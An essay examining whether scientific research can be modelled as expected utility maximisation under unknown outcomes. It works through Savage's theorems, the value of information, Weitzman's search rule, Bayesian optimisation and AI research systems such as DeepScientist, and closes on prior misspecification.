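# Can scientific discovery be modelled as utility maximisation when the outcomes of research are unknown?

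## The parts of a decision problem, and what it means to model research as maximisation

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it does not know what its acts will lead to. In its standard form, expected utility theory, the agent scores each possible result of an act by how good it would be, weights the scores by how probable the results are, and takes the act with the highest weighted average. Economists apply the theory to consumers and investors, and statisticians apply it to the design of experiments. It is harder to say whether the theory fits scientific discovery, because a scientist at the edge of a subject may have no list of possible results, or may learn from an experiment that the list was wrong. An investor can usually describe the possible results in advance, since they are all sums of money.

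Suppose a laboratory is looking for a better superconductor, a material that carries electric current with no resistance. Superconductors work only below a critical temperature, and the higher it is, the less cooling they need. The laboratory has furnace time for one batch this month and must decide what to make.

An *act* is something the laboratory can choose to do, such as synthesising compound A. An *outcome* is what results from an act, described in as much detail as the laboratory cares about; here it is the critical temperature of the sample. A *state* describes everything outside the laboratory's control that affects the outcome. Each state determines an *outcome function*, the rule that gives the outcome each act would produce. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number. These numbers rank the outcomes and measure how much better one is than another.

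Suppose the laboratory takes seriously two rules for how composition governs critical temperature, and thinks Rule 2 the more probable. With invented figures, and temperatures in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), its problem looks like this:

| Act | Rule 1 holds (probability 0.3) | Rule 2 holds (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesise A | superconducts up to 160 K (utility 100) | never superconducts (utility 0) | 30 |
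| Synthesise B | superconducts up to 60 K (utility 20) | superconducts up to 90 K (utility 40) | 34 |
| Refine C, a known compound | superconducts up to 70 K (utility 25) | superconducts up to 70 K (utility 25) | 25 |

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher, gives the general pattern in a handbook chapter: *n* acts and *m* states make a table with *n* times *m* outcomes. The last column comes from the formula

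$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(o(a,s))$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $o(a,s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in that state, and $u$ is the utility function. For compound B this is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34, so a laboratory with these numbers makes B. Compound A overtakes B once the probability of Rule 1 passes one third. A laboratory that cared only about getting past 150 K, and gave every lesser result a utility of zero, would make A however small that probability was, provided it was not zero. Someone who sees the laboratory make A therefore cannot tell whether it is optimistic about Rule 1 or indifferent to modest gains.

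### What the two theorems prove

Two famous theorems start with an agent's preferences and show when utilities and probabilities can describe them. The laboratory therefore may not need to supply these numbers before it can decide.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the earlier theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are acts whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on the agent's preferences. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that likes Z at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as X, to like Z at least as much as X. Continuity requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires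 that the agent's preference between two lotteries not depend on any part they share. The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose a sample that never superconducts has utility 0 and a 160 K superconductor has utility 100. If the laboratory is indifferent between a certain 90 K superconductor and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the 160 K one and a 60 per cent chance of a sample that never superconducts, then the 90 K superconductor has utility 40. This number represents only the laboratory's indifference between those two options, on a scale whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. The construction does not make 40 an amount of satisfaction or scientific worth.

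No laboratory has known probabilities for its theories, though, so the statistician Leonard Savage developed an account that doesn't require them. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a set of postulates chooses as if by the formula above, with a utility function and a single probability function that are both derived from those preferences. For example, suppose a laboratory can choose between a prize if Rule 1 holds and the same prize if Rule 2 holds. If it picks the bet on Rule 2, it thinks Rule 2 more probable.

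Savage's most disputed postulate grew out of what he called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win. Similarly, a laboratory that would want a new furnace under either rule does not need to settle which rule holds before ordering one.

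Savage's result requires the agent to rank every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including pairings that no one could bring about. Since "superconducts up to 160 K" is one of the laboratory's outcomes, there has to be an "act" that yields it even in a state where nothing superconducts above 90 K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a tension inside the theory, because the postulates are plausible only when the outcomes are described in detail, and more detail makes more of the acts nonsensical. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version needs no such acts, but in his theory an agent's preferences generally don't determine a single probability function.

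Both theorems show only that an agent who meets their conditions will "choose as though maximizing" expected utility, as Binmore (2017) puts it in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. The conditions require the agent to be consistent, but her probabilities need not be accurate. Binmore, an economist, describes a gambler who bets consistently at roulette using the wrong probabilities because she feels lucky that day. A laboratory that was 90 per cent sure of Rule 1 because of a dream could also satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

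Savage saw two uses for his theory. He called it "crude and shallow" as a prediction of what people do, though practical within limits. The use he wanted was "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as people use logic to catch contradictions among their beliefs. A research director could use it this way without supposing that it describes how the staff choose compounds.

### Small worlds and the grand world

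Savage defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", where the world is whatever object the person is concerned about, such as an egg. If each egg in a dozen is either good or rotten, the dozen has 4,096 possible states, and the statement "the brown egg is rotten" is true in 2,048 of them. Someone who attends only to the brown egg makes a smaller world out of a larger one by ignoring whether the other eggs are good or rotten. The columns of the laboratory's table are small-world states because "Rule 1 holds" lumps together every furnace temperature, impurity level and cooling rate that might affect the sample. The grand world leaves out no relevant distinction, and at the limit it is the whole history of the universe.

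The number of possible acts grows with the number of states. Savage treated a chain of decisions as a single decision about a plan, so that "make A, and if it fails make B" is one act. He summed up this idea with the proverb "Look before you leap". With ten candidate compounds and a yes-or-no result from each, there are 810 plans for testing two compounds in turn without repeats, and more than 3.3 million for testing three. Savage himself thought it "utterly ridiculous" to ask anyone to choose one plan for a whole life, and beyond human power to plan even a picnic that way. People instead cut the problem down until this kind of planning becomes feasible. He had no rule for how to do this and suspected that no general rule exists.

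Binmore thinks that later followers of Savage forgot this restriction, and science is his clearest example of a world too large for the theory. On his account, Savage expected people to form their probabilities by starting with snap judgements, working out what those would commit them to under each piece of evidence they might receive, and revising them until they were consistent. Savage did something like this himself when the economist Maurice Allais caught him in an inconsistency. The procedure requires a list of all the evidence that could arrive. But in science, Binmore writes, nobody can guess which state spaces people will later find reasonable, and no one would blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

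Savage was somewhat more open to large worlds than this suggests. He wrote that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. His reasons for staying small were human limits and a suspicion that nobody could make an all-inclusive world precise. A defender can therefore hold that the grand world is the ideal and that small worlds approximate it. This seems right when the laboratory could write down the finer states given more time, as with furnace temperatures. It is much less convincing when the laboratory lacks the concepts needed to describe those states, because the small world then has nothing definite to approximate.

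People often know that their list of states is too coarse, and this can affect their choices. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, describe an oil trader who can think of only two contingencies, peace or war in the Middle East. As far as she can tell, the price could be anywhere from $70 to $115 a barrel in peace and from $85 to $130 in war. She is offered a choice between winning $1,000 if her oil contract pays more than a certain amount and winning $1,000 if a roulette ball lands in one of 13 pockets out of 37. She chooses roulette. Then the bets are reversed, so that she wins if the contract does *not* pay that much or if the ball lands in one of the other 24 pockets. She chooses roulette again. No single probability for the oil contract fits both choices. Walker and Dietz still consider her reasonable, because she understands roulette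 and knows that she does not understand oil. A laboratory that prefers to bet on a well-studied family of compounds over an unfamiliar one, whether the bet is for or against success, would be breaking Savage's postulates for the same reason.

### Five kinds of ignorance

"The outcomes of research are unknown" can mean several different things, and they make different trouble for the table.

- The laboratory has listed the candidate outcome functions and does not know which of them is true. This is the position as drawn: Rule 1 or Rule 2.
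- The true outcome function is missing from the list. Perhaps strain in the crystal governs the critical temperature, and neither rule mentions strain. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 still add up to one, so the laboratory has left no probability for the truth. An agent in this condition suffers from *misspecification*.
- Nobody has thought of the acts that would help. The goal is clear enough (a higher critical temperature), but the best route to it is a compound or a way of growing crystals that has no row in the table.
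- Nobody has conceived of the outcome. The sample does something for which physics has no concept yet, and so no one could have written it into a cell. This is *unawareness*, and it differs from thinking an outcome unlikely, because an agent who thinks an outcome unlikely already has a description of it and a small number to go with it.
- The utility function has no sensible value for what turns up. The sample never superconducts, but it converts waste heat into electricity unusually well. The laboratory can describe what it has made perfectly well. Its utilities rank critical temperatures, though, and on that scale the discovery is one more failure.

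A single experiment can involve several of these at once. Savage's theorem applies directly only when the possible answers are already listed. If someone does not know what an act would lead to, Savage's remedy is to split the states further until each act has one outcome in each state, which requires a list of possible answers to split them by. In the other cases the table lacks a column, a row, the contents of a cell or a usable number.

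The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Savage's theory is neutral about which states and outcomes belong in the decision table. They could be all the logically possible ones, those an outside modeller recognises, or those the decision-maker recognises. A historian writing fifty years after a discovery could fill in every row and column and show that the laboratory had done just what a maximiser would do. That would be true of the historian's table, but the laboratory's staff could not have used that table to decide anything.

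### Three claims and a twitching robot

Calling research utility maximisation can mean any of three claims. The first is that *some* utility function represents the researcher's choices, in the sense of the theorems. The second is that a particular utility function predicts those choices, so that a person who knew it could tell what the laboratory would make next. The third, about mechanism, is that the researcher, or the researcher's software, stores probabilities and utilities and computes with them.

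Whether a researcher's choices fit a utility function is a separate question from whether she calculates expected utilities. A chemist who picks compounds by trained hunch may be very predictable from a utility function that she has never written down. A laboratory may run a program that computes expected utilities but let the most senior professor overrule it. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes several hypotheses about agents that behave as if they maximised a utility function. A commenter on the post adds that such behaviour does not establish what the agent's internal architecture is. The commenter's example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, which does not have separate modules for inference and decisions.

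The claim that some utility function represents the choices is weak, because a utility function can be constructed to fit any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against people who argue from the theorems that a capable AI must pursue goals. He imagined a robot that just twitches. A utility function over the robot's whole history can assign 1 whenever the robot does what it would in fact do after that history, and 0 whenever it does anything else. The robot then scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so it is a perfect maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the same basic observation before Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, written in reply to him, extends it to every object in the universe, since each object maximises the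 utility function that gives 1 to whatever that object actually causes.

A laboratory that tested the compounds in the catalogue in alphabetical order and ignored all its results would count as a maximiser by the same standard.

The theorems rule out a pattern of choices only once somebody has fixed which differences between outcomes count. One example is the pattern that Allais found. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Yet many also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 chances pay, so the pair violates Independence. But the violation disappears if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". Similarly, a laboratory that chose A over B in March, B over C in April and C over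 A in May seems to have circular preferences, but the circle disappears if A in March counts as a different outcome from A in May.

Another commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried to restrict the utility function to reasonable ones, but couldn't find a restriction that worked. Requiring the function to be simple excludes human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to depend only on the state of the world at a moment excludes people who care about the past. Requiring that a human could understand it excludes alien values that might be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different response, which is to accept that the theory forbids nothing by itself and use it to organise what an agent believes and wants. This response is respectable, but it can't settle whether research is maximisation, because it allows anything to count as maximisation.

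The reply to Shah starts from the concession that everything maximises something and turns to a better question, which is when it is a *good idea* to model a thing that way. For research, a workable answer is to restrict when and how the utility function is chosen and leave its content open. First, someone must be able to specify the utility function before the discovery, without inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Second, it must rule out some behaviour. A *fixed utility* is a utility function that meets the first condition and that the findings do not later change.

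The twitching robot fails this test because its utility function is copied from its behaviour and could have been copied from any other behaviour just as easily. The laboratory's table passes because its utilities and probabilities imply that the laboratory will make B, so the model is wrong if the laboratory makes A. The probabilities also have to be recorded in advance, because a modeller who can change Rule 1 from 0.3 to 0.4 afterwards can explain A as easily as B. The chemist with the hunches can pass too, since nobody in the laboratory needs to do the arithmetic. A utility function that gives high marks to "whatever proves important" fails. The laboratory could write it down in advance, but every choice in the table is compatible with it until someone adds a way to tell beforehand which compounds are likely to prove important.

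## When the outcome function is unknown but the candidates are listed

The laboratory in the table has written down two rules for superconductivity and does not know which is true. This is the mildest of the five kinds of ignorance. A defender of the maximising model can argue that not knowing the outcome function is no obstacle once the laboratory has listed its acts and outcomes, because it can then list every possible function.

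### Every possible function as a state

If we don't know what each act would produce, we can define a state as a function that assigns an outcome to every act. Karni and Vierø (2014) define states this way in *Awareness of Unawareness* and trace the method to Schmeidler and Wakker (1987) and Karni and Schmeidler (1991). Their example has two medicines, each of which can succeed or fail. This gives four states: both succeed, only the first succeeds, only the second succeeds, or neither does. With $k$ outcomes and $n$ acts, there are $k^n$ states.

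Suppose the laboratory is considering two new compounds, D and E, and cares only whether each one "works", meaning that it superconducts above a target temperature. The last two columns give two different priors, using invented figures.

| State | D | E | Prior if D and E are chemically similar | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | works | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | works | fails | 0.1 | 0.25 |
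| 3 | fails | works | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | fails | fails | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The expected utility formula still applies, with these functions as the states. One of the four rows must be right, whereas Rule 1 and Rule 2 could both have been wrong. Whatever the true theory of superconductivity is, it implies that D works or fails and that E works or fails, so it matches one row on everything the laboratory cares about. The researchers can use the formula without having thought of that theory, as long as they have a complete list of acts and outcomes and a prior that gives every row a probability above zero.

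Both priors give each compound an even chance of working, but they differ in how D's result changes the probability that E works. Under the first prior, that probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 if D works and drops to 0.2 if D fails. Under the uniform prior, it stays at 0.5 either way.

The table can become too large to fill in by hand. Ten compounds make 1,024 rows, and a hundred compounds with their critical temperatures sorted into ten bands make 10<sup>100</sup>. A statistical model can still assign probabilities to all the rows by a formula. Some rows also differ in ways nobody could ever check. For example, a patient who takes the first medicine today will never learn what the second would have done today. This is not a problem for a single choice, because the expected utility of an act depends only on that act's own chances. It matters more when someone wants to learn about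 one act from another, because what they learn depends on how the prior divides probability among whole rows.

### What a free experiment is worth

A prior over functions can also be used to calculate the value of an experiment. Suppose a laboratory can either develop compound E (act *a*), which is equally likely to work, with a utility of 10, or fail, with a utility of 0, or refine the known compound C (act *b*), which has a certain utility of 4. Without more information, the laboratory should choose *a*, for an expected utility of 5. Now suppose it can first run a free test that reveals whether E works. It will then choose *a* if E works and *b* if it doesn't, which raises the expected utility to 7. The test is therefore worth 2, and the laboratory should run it even if it isn't free, provided that running it lowers utility by less than 2.

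In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result. It concerns an agent who maximises expected utility and revises her probabilities by *conditionalisation*, which means that her new probability for each state is her old probability for it given what she has just learned. For such an agent, free information before a decision never lowers expected utility. The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the act that looks best now. After any result $e$ the agent can still choose $a^*$, so the act she then prefers must be at least as good, given $e$, as $a^*$ is. Weighting each result by its probability and adding up gives

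$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a^* \mid e) \;=\; EU(a^*)$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if $a^*$ would still be a best choice after every possible result.

Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson saw this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

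The same calculation works for imperfect tests. If the test of E is right 80 per cent of the time, a good result makes *a* worth 8 and a bad one makes it worth 2. The laboratory switches to *b* after a bad result, so it averages 6 and the test is worth 1. A test that is right between 50 and 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because *a* would still beat *b* after a bad result. Under the first prior in the table, D's result is an 80 per cent test of E, so if a rival group is about to publish its result for D, the laboratory gains 1 by waiting for the paper, whereas it gains nothing under the uniform prior.

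This result matters for modelling research as maximisation because it explains why an agent who cares only about outcomes would run experiments, even if she doesn't value information for its own sake. But the guarantee holds only on average, and that average is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. A particular experimental result can mislead her, and a prior that omits the truth can make a worthless experiment look valuable.

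### When it pays not to look

Good's proof requires the agent not only to conditionalise but to be certain that she will, as the philosopher Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can decline, make a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or make a wild bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Without further information, her best options are to decline or make the mild bet, and both have an expected value of zero. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should think the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads, so the mild bet on heads is worth a third of a dollar and the wild one minus $2.

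But Ann suspects that she may overreact to the first toss, become 90 per cent sure of heads and make the wild bet. (The two bets tie at exactly 90 per cent, so the example needs her to be slightly surer.) If she gives this a probability of ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative once ε exceeds 1/7, and Ann then does better not to look, even if she would not in fact overreact.

Neth also proves a more general result. If an agent's possible lapses have nothing to do with which act is best, then for any chance of failing to conditionalise, however small, there is some decision before which she should refuse free information. This is less damaging to Good's argument than it sounds, because the decision has to be chosen to suit the lapse. In Ann's case, she should still look if she puts her chance of overreacting at one in ten. Neth's practical examples are cases where people tend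 to give evidence too much weight, such as medical tests that lead to unnecessary treatment, or a student's name on an exam paper. A research group that tends to chase every early positive result is in a similar position.

Good's theorem also may not hold when gathering information takes money or time, or when it changes the acts' chances of success, as when an experiment alerts a competitor. The theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability for each state. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing decision theories for them. The oil trader who preferred the roulette bet to both a bet on oil and a bet against it had no single probability for oil, so the theorem does not cover her.

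### In what order to try the projects

A laboratory usually has several projects and has to decide where to start. In principle it could follow Savage's advice and treat the whole chain of decisions as a single choice of plan, but the number of plans soon becomes unmanageable. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) found a class of problems with a very simple answer.

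In Weitzman's model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box has an opening cost and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. One of Weitzman's examples is a firm that develops rival technologies for making the same product but will use only one of them.

Each box gets a *reservation price* $z$. If results arrive without delay, $z$ is the solution of

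$$c = E[\max(X - z,\, 0)]$$

where $c$ is the cost of opening the box and $X$ is the unknown reward. The right side is the improvement that Pandora could expect from the box if she already held a reward worth $z$. So $z$ is the value of the reward in hand at which opening the box just stops being worth the cost. Weitzman proved that she should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she holds a reward above the reservation price of every box still closed.

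Suppose a speculative project P costs 1 and yields 10 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, while a safe project S costs 1 and yields 4 for certain. For P the equation is 1 = 0.2 × (10 − z), so z is 5. For S it is 1 = 4 − z, so z is 3. The rule therefore puts P first, even though its expected value net of cost is only 1, compared with 3 for S.

- **P first.** The laboratory pays 1. With probability 0.2 it gets 10 and stops. Otherwise it goes on to S, which nets 3. The plan is worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4.
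- **S first.** The laboratory pays 1 and holds 4. Since 4 is below P's reservation price of 5, it pays another 1 to try P, and ends with 10 or 4. The plan is worth −2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

The difference of 0.2 arises because P has a one in five chance of succeeding, which would save the cost of S. Starting with S never saves anything, because P is still worth trying even after S's best outcome.

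Weitzman's example has the same structure but more realistic figures. A process called alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and it has the higher average reward, yet the best plan starts with omega. The gain from starting with omega is small, 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

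The reservation price depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search, not on how bad a project's bad results are. If P yielded 4 instead of 0 when it failed, its reservation price would still be 5. Weitzman concluded that projects with a low probability of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation". This defence of speculative research needs no appeal to boldness or curiosity, because it follows from maximisation by an agent with no taste for risk.

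The rule depends heavily on its assumptions, as Weitzman said. For example, if the laboratory has furnace time for only one batch, it should choose S. The rule also assumes that the searcher wants only the best result. Olszewski and Weber note in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that it does not address cases where the payoff depends on everything found. A laboratory may be such a case, since it can normally publish both discoveries if it makes two.

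Of the model's assumptions, research most often violates independence, which requires that the contents of one box give Pandora no information about the others. Suppose the laboratory can also make a measurement, M, which costs 0.5, has no use in itself and reveals whether P would succeed. Its reservation price is −0.5, so by the rule the laboratory would never make it. But if the laboratory measures first, it can go straight to P when P will succeed and to S when it won't. That plan is worth −0.5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.7, more than the 3.4 without M. Much basic research is like M, and it fits the model even less well when a result makes possible a project that was not among the original boxes.

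Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, boxes closely correlated with others should be opened earlier, but he could find no simple rule except in elementary cases. None of this refutes the expected utility model, since I used it to work out that M is worth making. But the shortcut fails, so the laboratory has to compare whole plans, and there may be far too many to compare.

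A related result covers projects that pay out gradually. The *Gittins index* of a line of research, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the guaranteed yearly income that would be just as attractive as starting on that line with the option of switching to the guaranteed income later. If the lines are independent, do not change while nobody works on them, and have future payoffs discounted at a constant rate, the best policy is always to work on the line with the highest index. Suppose a new line will yield either 1 a year for ever or nothing, with equal chances, and a year's work shows which. If each year's income is worth 90 per cent as much as the previous year's, the line's index is about 0.91, which is higher than its average yield of 0.5 because the researcher can switch to the guaranteed income if the line yields nothing. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, teaches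 the same reasoning through job search, with occupations or college majors as Pandora's boxes.

### Bayesian optimisation

When one candidate's result does give information about others, laboratories can use *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for finding the best of many candidates when each test takes a lot of time or money. These methods use a prior over functions and work in a loop, without comparing whole plans.

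1. **Fit a surrogate model.** This is a cheap statistical stand-in for the unknown function. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of all the candidates as jointly normal (bell-curved) and gives similar candidates highly correlated values.
2. **Read off a prediction and an uncertainty for each untested candidate.** Testing one compound shifts the predictions for its relatives and narrows their uncertainty.
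3. **Score the candidates with an acquisition rule.** The rule combines prediction and uncertainty into one number that represents how useful a test would be.
4. **Test the candidate with the highest score,** add the result to the data, and start again.

A popular acquisition rule is expected improvement. If the best result so far is $y^*$, and the model predicts a value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ for a candidate, its score is

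$$E[\max(Y - y^*, 0)] = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. The left side is the same expression as in Weitzman's equation, with the best result in hand in place of $z$.

Suppose the laboratory expects 60 K from every compound in a family, with a standard deviation of 20 K. It tests one, and the sample superconducts up to 90 K. The model now gives these figures for three others:

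| Candidate | Correlation with the tested compound | New prediction | Expected improvement on 90 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.995 | 90 K, standard deviation 2 | 0.7 K |
| Cousin | 0.8 | 84 K, standard deviation 12 | 2.4 K |
| Unrelated compound | 0 | 60 K, standard deviation 20 | 0.6 K |

The near copy has the best predicted result and the unrelated compound has the most uncertainty, but the laboratory should test the cousin, which is fairly high on both. The method thus trades off exploiting what it has found against exploring elsewhere.

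Boley (2026), in *Epistemic AI Agents for Exploring Chemical Design and Synthesis Spaces*, uses expected improvement to search double perovskites, a family of crystals, for those that best resist compression. The candidates are combinations of chemical elements at fixed positions in the crystal, so the list of acts is complete before the search begins. Boley compared a Gaussian process with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The Gaussian process did better, which Boley attributes to its estimates of uncertainty.

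For materials searches of this kind, the maximising model literally describes the software, including the claim about mechanism. But the software is short-sighted, because expected improvement values each test as though it were the last. It would therefore assign no value to the measurement M, which improves nothing directly.

### DeepScientist

It is a bigger step to apply the same scheme to research in general. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, took it with a system that looks for new methods in AI research. They assume that each possible method $I$ has a scientific value $f(I)$, given by a hidden function that is very expensive to evaluate, and they define the aim of discovery as finding

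$$I^* = \arg\max_{I} f(I)$$

that is, the method with the highest value. The system starts from a published method and its code. A large language model reads a growing store of papers and past results, identifies weaknesses in the method and proposes ideas for fixing them. Another language model, in the role of a reviewer, serves as the surrogate. It gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and exploration value. The acquisition rule adds the three scores with equal weights, and the idea with the highest total goes to a coding agent, which implements and tests it. If the idea beats the published method, the system runs further experiments and writes a paper.

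Weng and colleagues ran the system on three problems for up to a month, using 16 graphics processors (GPUs). The runs took more than 20,000 GPU hours and cost about $100,000. The system produced about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them, of which 21 led to progress.

| Problem | Best human method | DeepScientist | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which AI agent in a team caused a failure, and when (accuracy) | 16.67% | 47.46% | 183.7% |
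| Speeding up a language model's output (tokens, or word pieces, per second) | 190.25 | 193.90 | 1.9% |
| Detecting AI-written text (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) | 0.800 | 0.863 | 7.9% |

The selection step mattered. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems, and practically none succeeded, compared with 1 to 3 per cent of the selected ideas. If selection had made no difference, about six of the 300 random ideas should have succeeded. Human experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60 per cent had ended early because of implementation errors, so many of the failures are little evidence about the quality of the ideas. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, both from 2025, so its success rate is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

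DeepScientist is good evidence that maximising a score fixed in advance can produce new methods, but weaker evidence that discovery *is* Bayesian optimisation. The reviewer's "exploration value" is a language model's opinion, whereas a Gaussian process would calculate uncertainty from a prior and the data. The hidden function $f$ is supposed to measure a method's ultimate impact, but the experiments measure its performance on a benchmark. Three human reviewers gave the system's five papers an average of 5.00 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They praised the ideas but criticised the thin experiments and missing comparisons, flaws that a benchmark score does not reflect. Di Ventra (2026) also treats discovery as optimisation, but argues that the criterion for judging solutions should evolve along with them.

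In Boley's search the chemist supplies the whole list of candidates at the start, whereas in DeepScientist a language model has to invent each candidate before the acquisition rule can score it. DeepScientist's optimisation therefore covers choosing candidates but not generating them. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the space of possible methods "is not explicitly defined", and that standard Bayesian optimisation was not designed to generate good hypotheses.

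### The prior does the work

All these methods learn about untested candidates from tested ones. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that no search method performs better than any other when averaged over all possible functions. The theorem applies when the sets of candidates and outcomes are finite and the methods never test the same candidate twice. If one method does better than another on some functions, it must do worse on the rest by the same total amount.

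To see why, suppose there are ten compounds and each either works or fails. There are 1,024 possible outcome functions, and the average gives them equal weight. If the laboratory tests three compounds and all three work, 128 functions remain, and each untested compound works in 64 of them. The same is true if all three fail. Each new test therefore has a one-half chance of success whatever the earlier results, so the laboratory can expect 2.5 successes in five tests whether it uses Bayesian optimisation, goes through the catalogue in alphabetical order, or avoids compounds that resemble past successes.

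This is the uniform prior from the table of D and E on a larger scale. Giving every function equal probability amounts to a very strong belief that no experiment bears on any other, though it may look like a modest way to express ignorance. Listing every function ensures that the true one is included, but does not by itself allow the laboratory to learn anything about a compound it hasn't made. For that, its prior must favour some functions over others, and expected utility theory does not specify which. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* compares Wolpert's work to David Hume's argument that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future, and says that it "calls the whole of science into question".

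The usual reply is that the world is not a random function. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, points out that practitioners care about a small set of functions with some structure, and use methods suited to them. Such functions are rare. Of all the ways in which a hundred compounds could work or fail, fewer than one in 500 trillion can be specified in 50 bits or less. But chemists have repeatedly found that similar compounds tend to behave similarly, which would be extremely unlikely if the function had been drawn at random from all the possibilities. This reasoning itself relies on past experience, as a follower of Hume can object, but every account of how science learns has that problem, so the maximising model is no worse off than its rivals.

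The theorem does change what the model explains. Two laboratories can have the same utilities, acquisition rule and budget, yet one can do far better because its prior treats the right compounds as similar. Some recent progress in Bayesian optimisation comes from improving the prior. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) encode proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules using the internal representations of large pretrained models, so the search starts with a learned estimate of which molecules are alike. Their acquisition rule, Thompson sampling, draws one function at random from those plausible under the model and tests whichever candidate is best under that function. On 61 benchmarks, this combination beat standard Gaussian processes and language models that picked candidates directly. DeepScientist's advantage over random choice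 also comes from prior knowledge, since its reviewer is a language model trained on a large body of earlier human writing.

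## When the true function is not among the candidates

A prior that favours some functions over others may also exclude the true one. The laboratory's prior is misspecified in this way if strain in the crystal, rather than Rule 1 or Rule 2, governs the critical temperature.

Giving the true theory zero probability is worse than thinking it unlikely, because no result can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the laboratory had instead given a strain theory one chance in a million, and each new result was ten times as probable under that theory as under the two rules. The strain theory would have about an even chance after six results and a 99 per cent chance after eight.

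Misspecification also differs from unawareness. A laboratory that knows about the strain theory but has ruled it out completely is misspecified, though not unaware. A laboratory that has never thought of strain can avoid misspecification by listing every combination of results, as in the table for D and E. But researchers usually want to generalise from a few compounds to many, and they tend to rely on a handful of theories to do so.

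### Why a Bayesian cannot recover from a zero

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H)$ is zero, the right side is zero too, whatever the evidence. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this also applies to a theory that someone proposes halfway through the research. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if an agent's prior includes the truth, her predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability one. A misspecified agent, whose prior leaves out the truth, has no such guarantee, and her predictions may stay wrong for ever.

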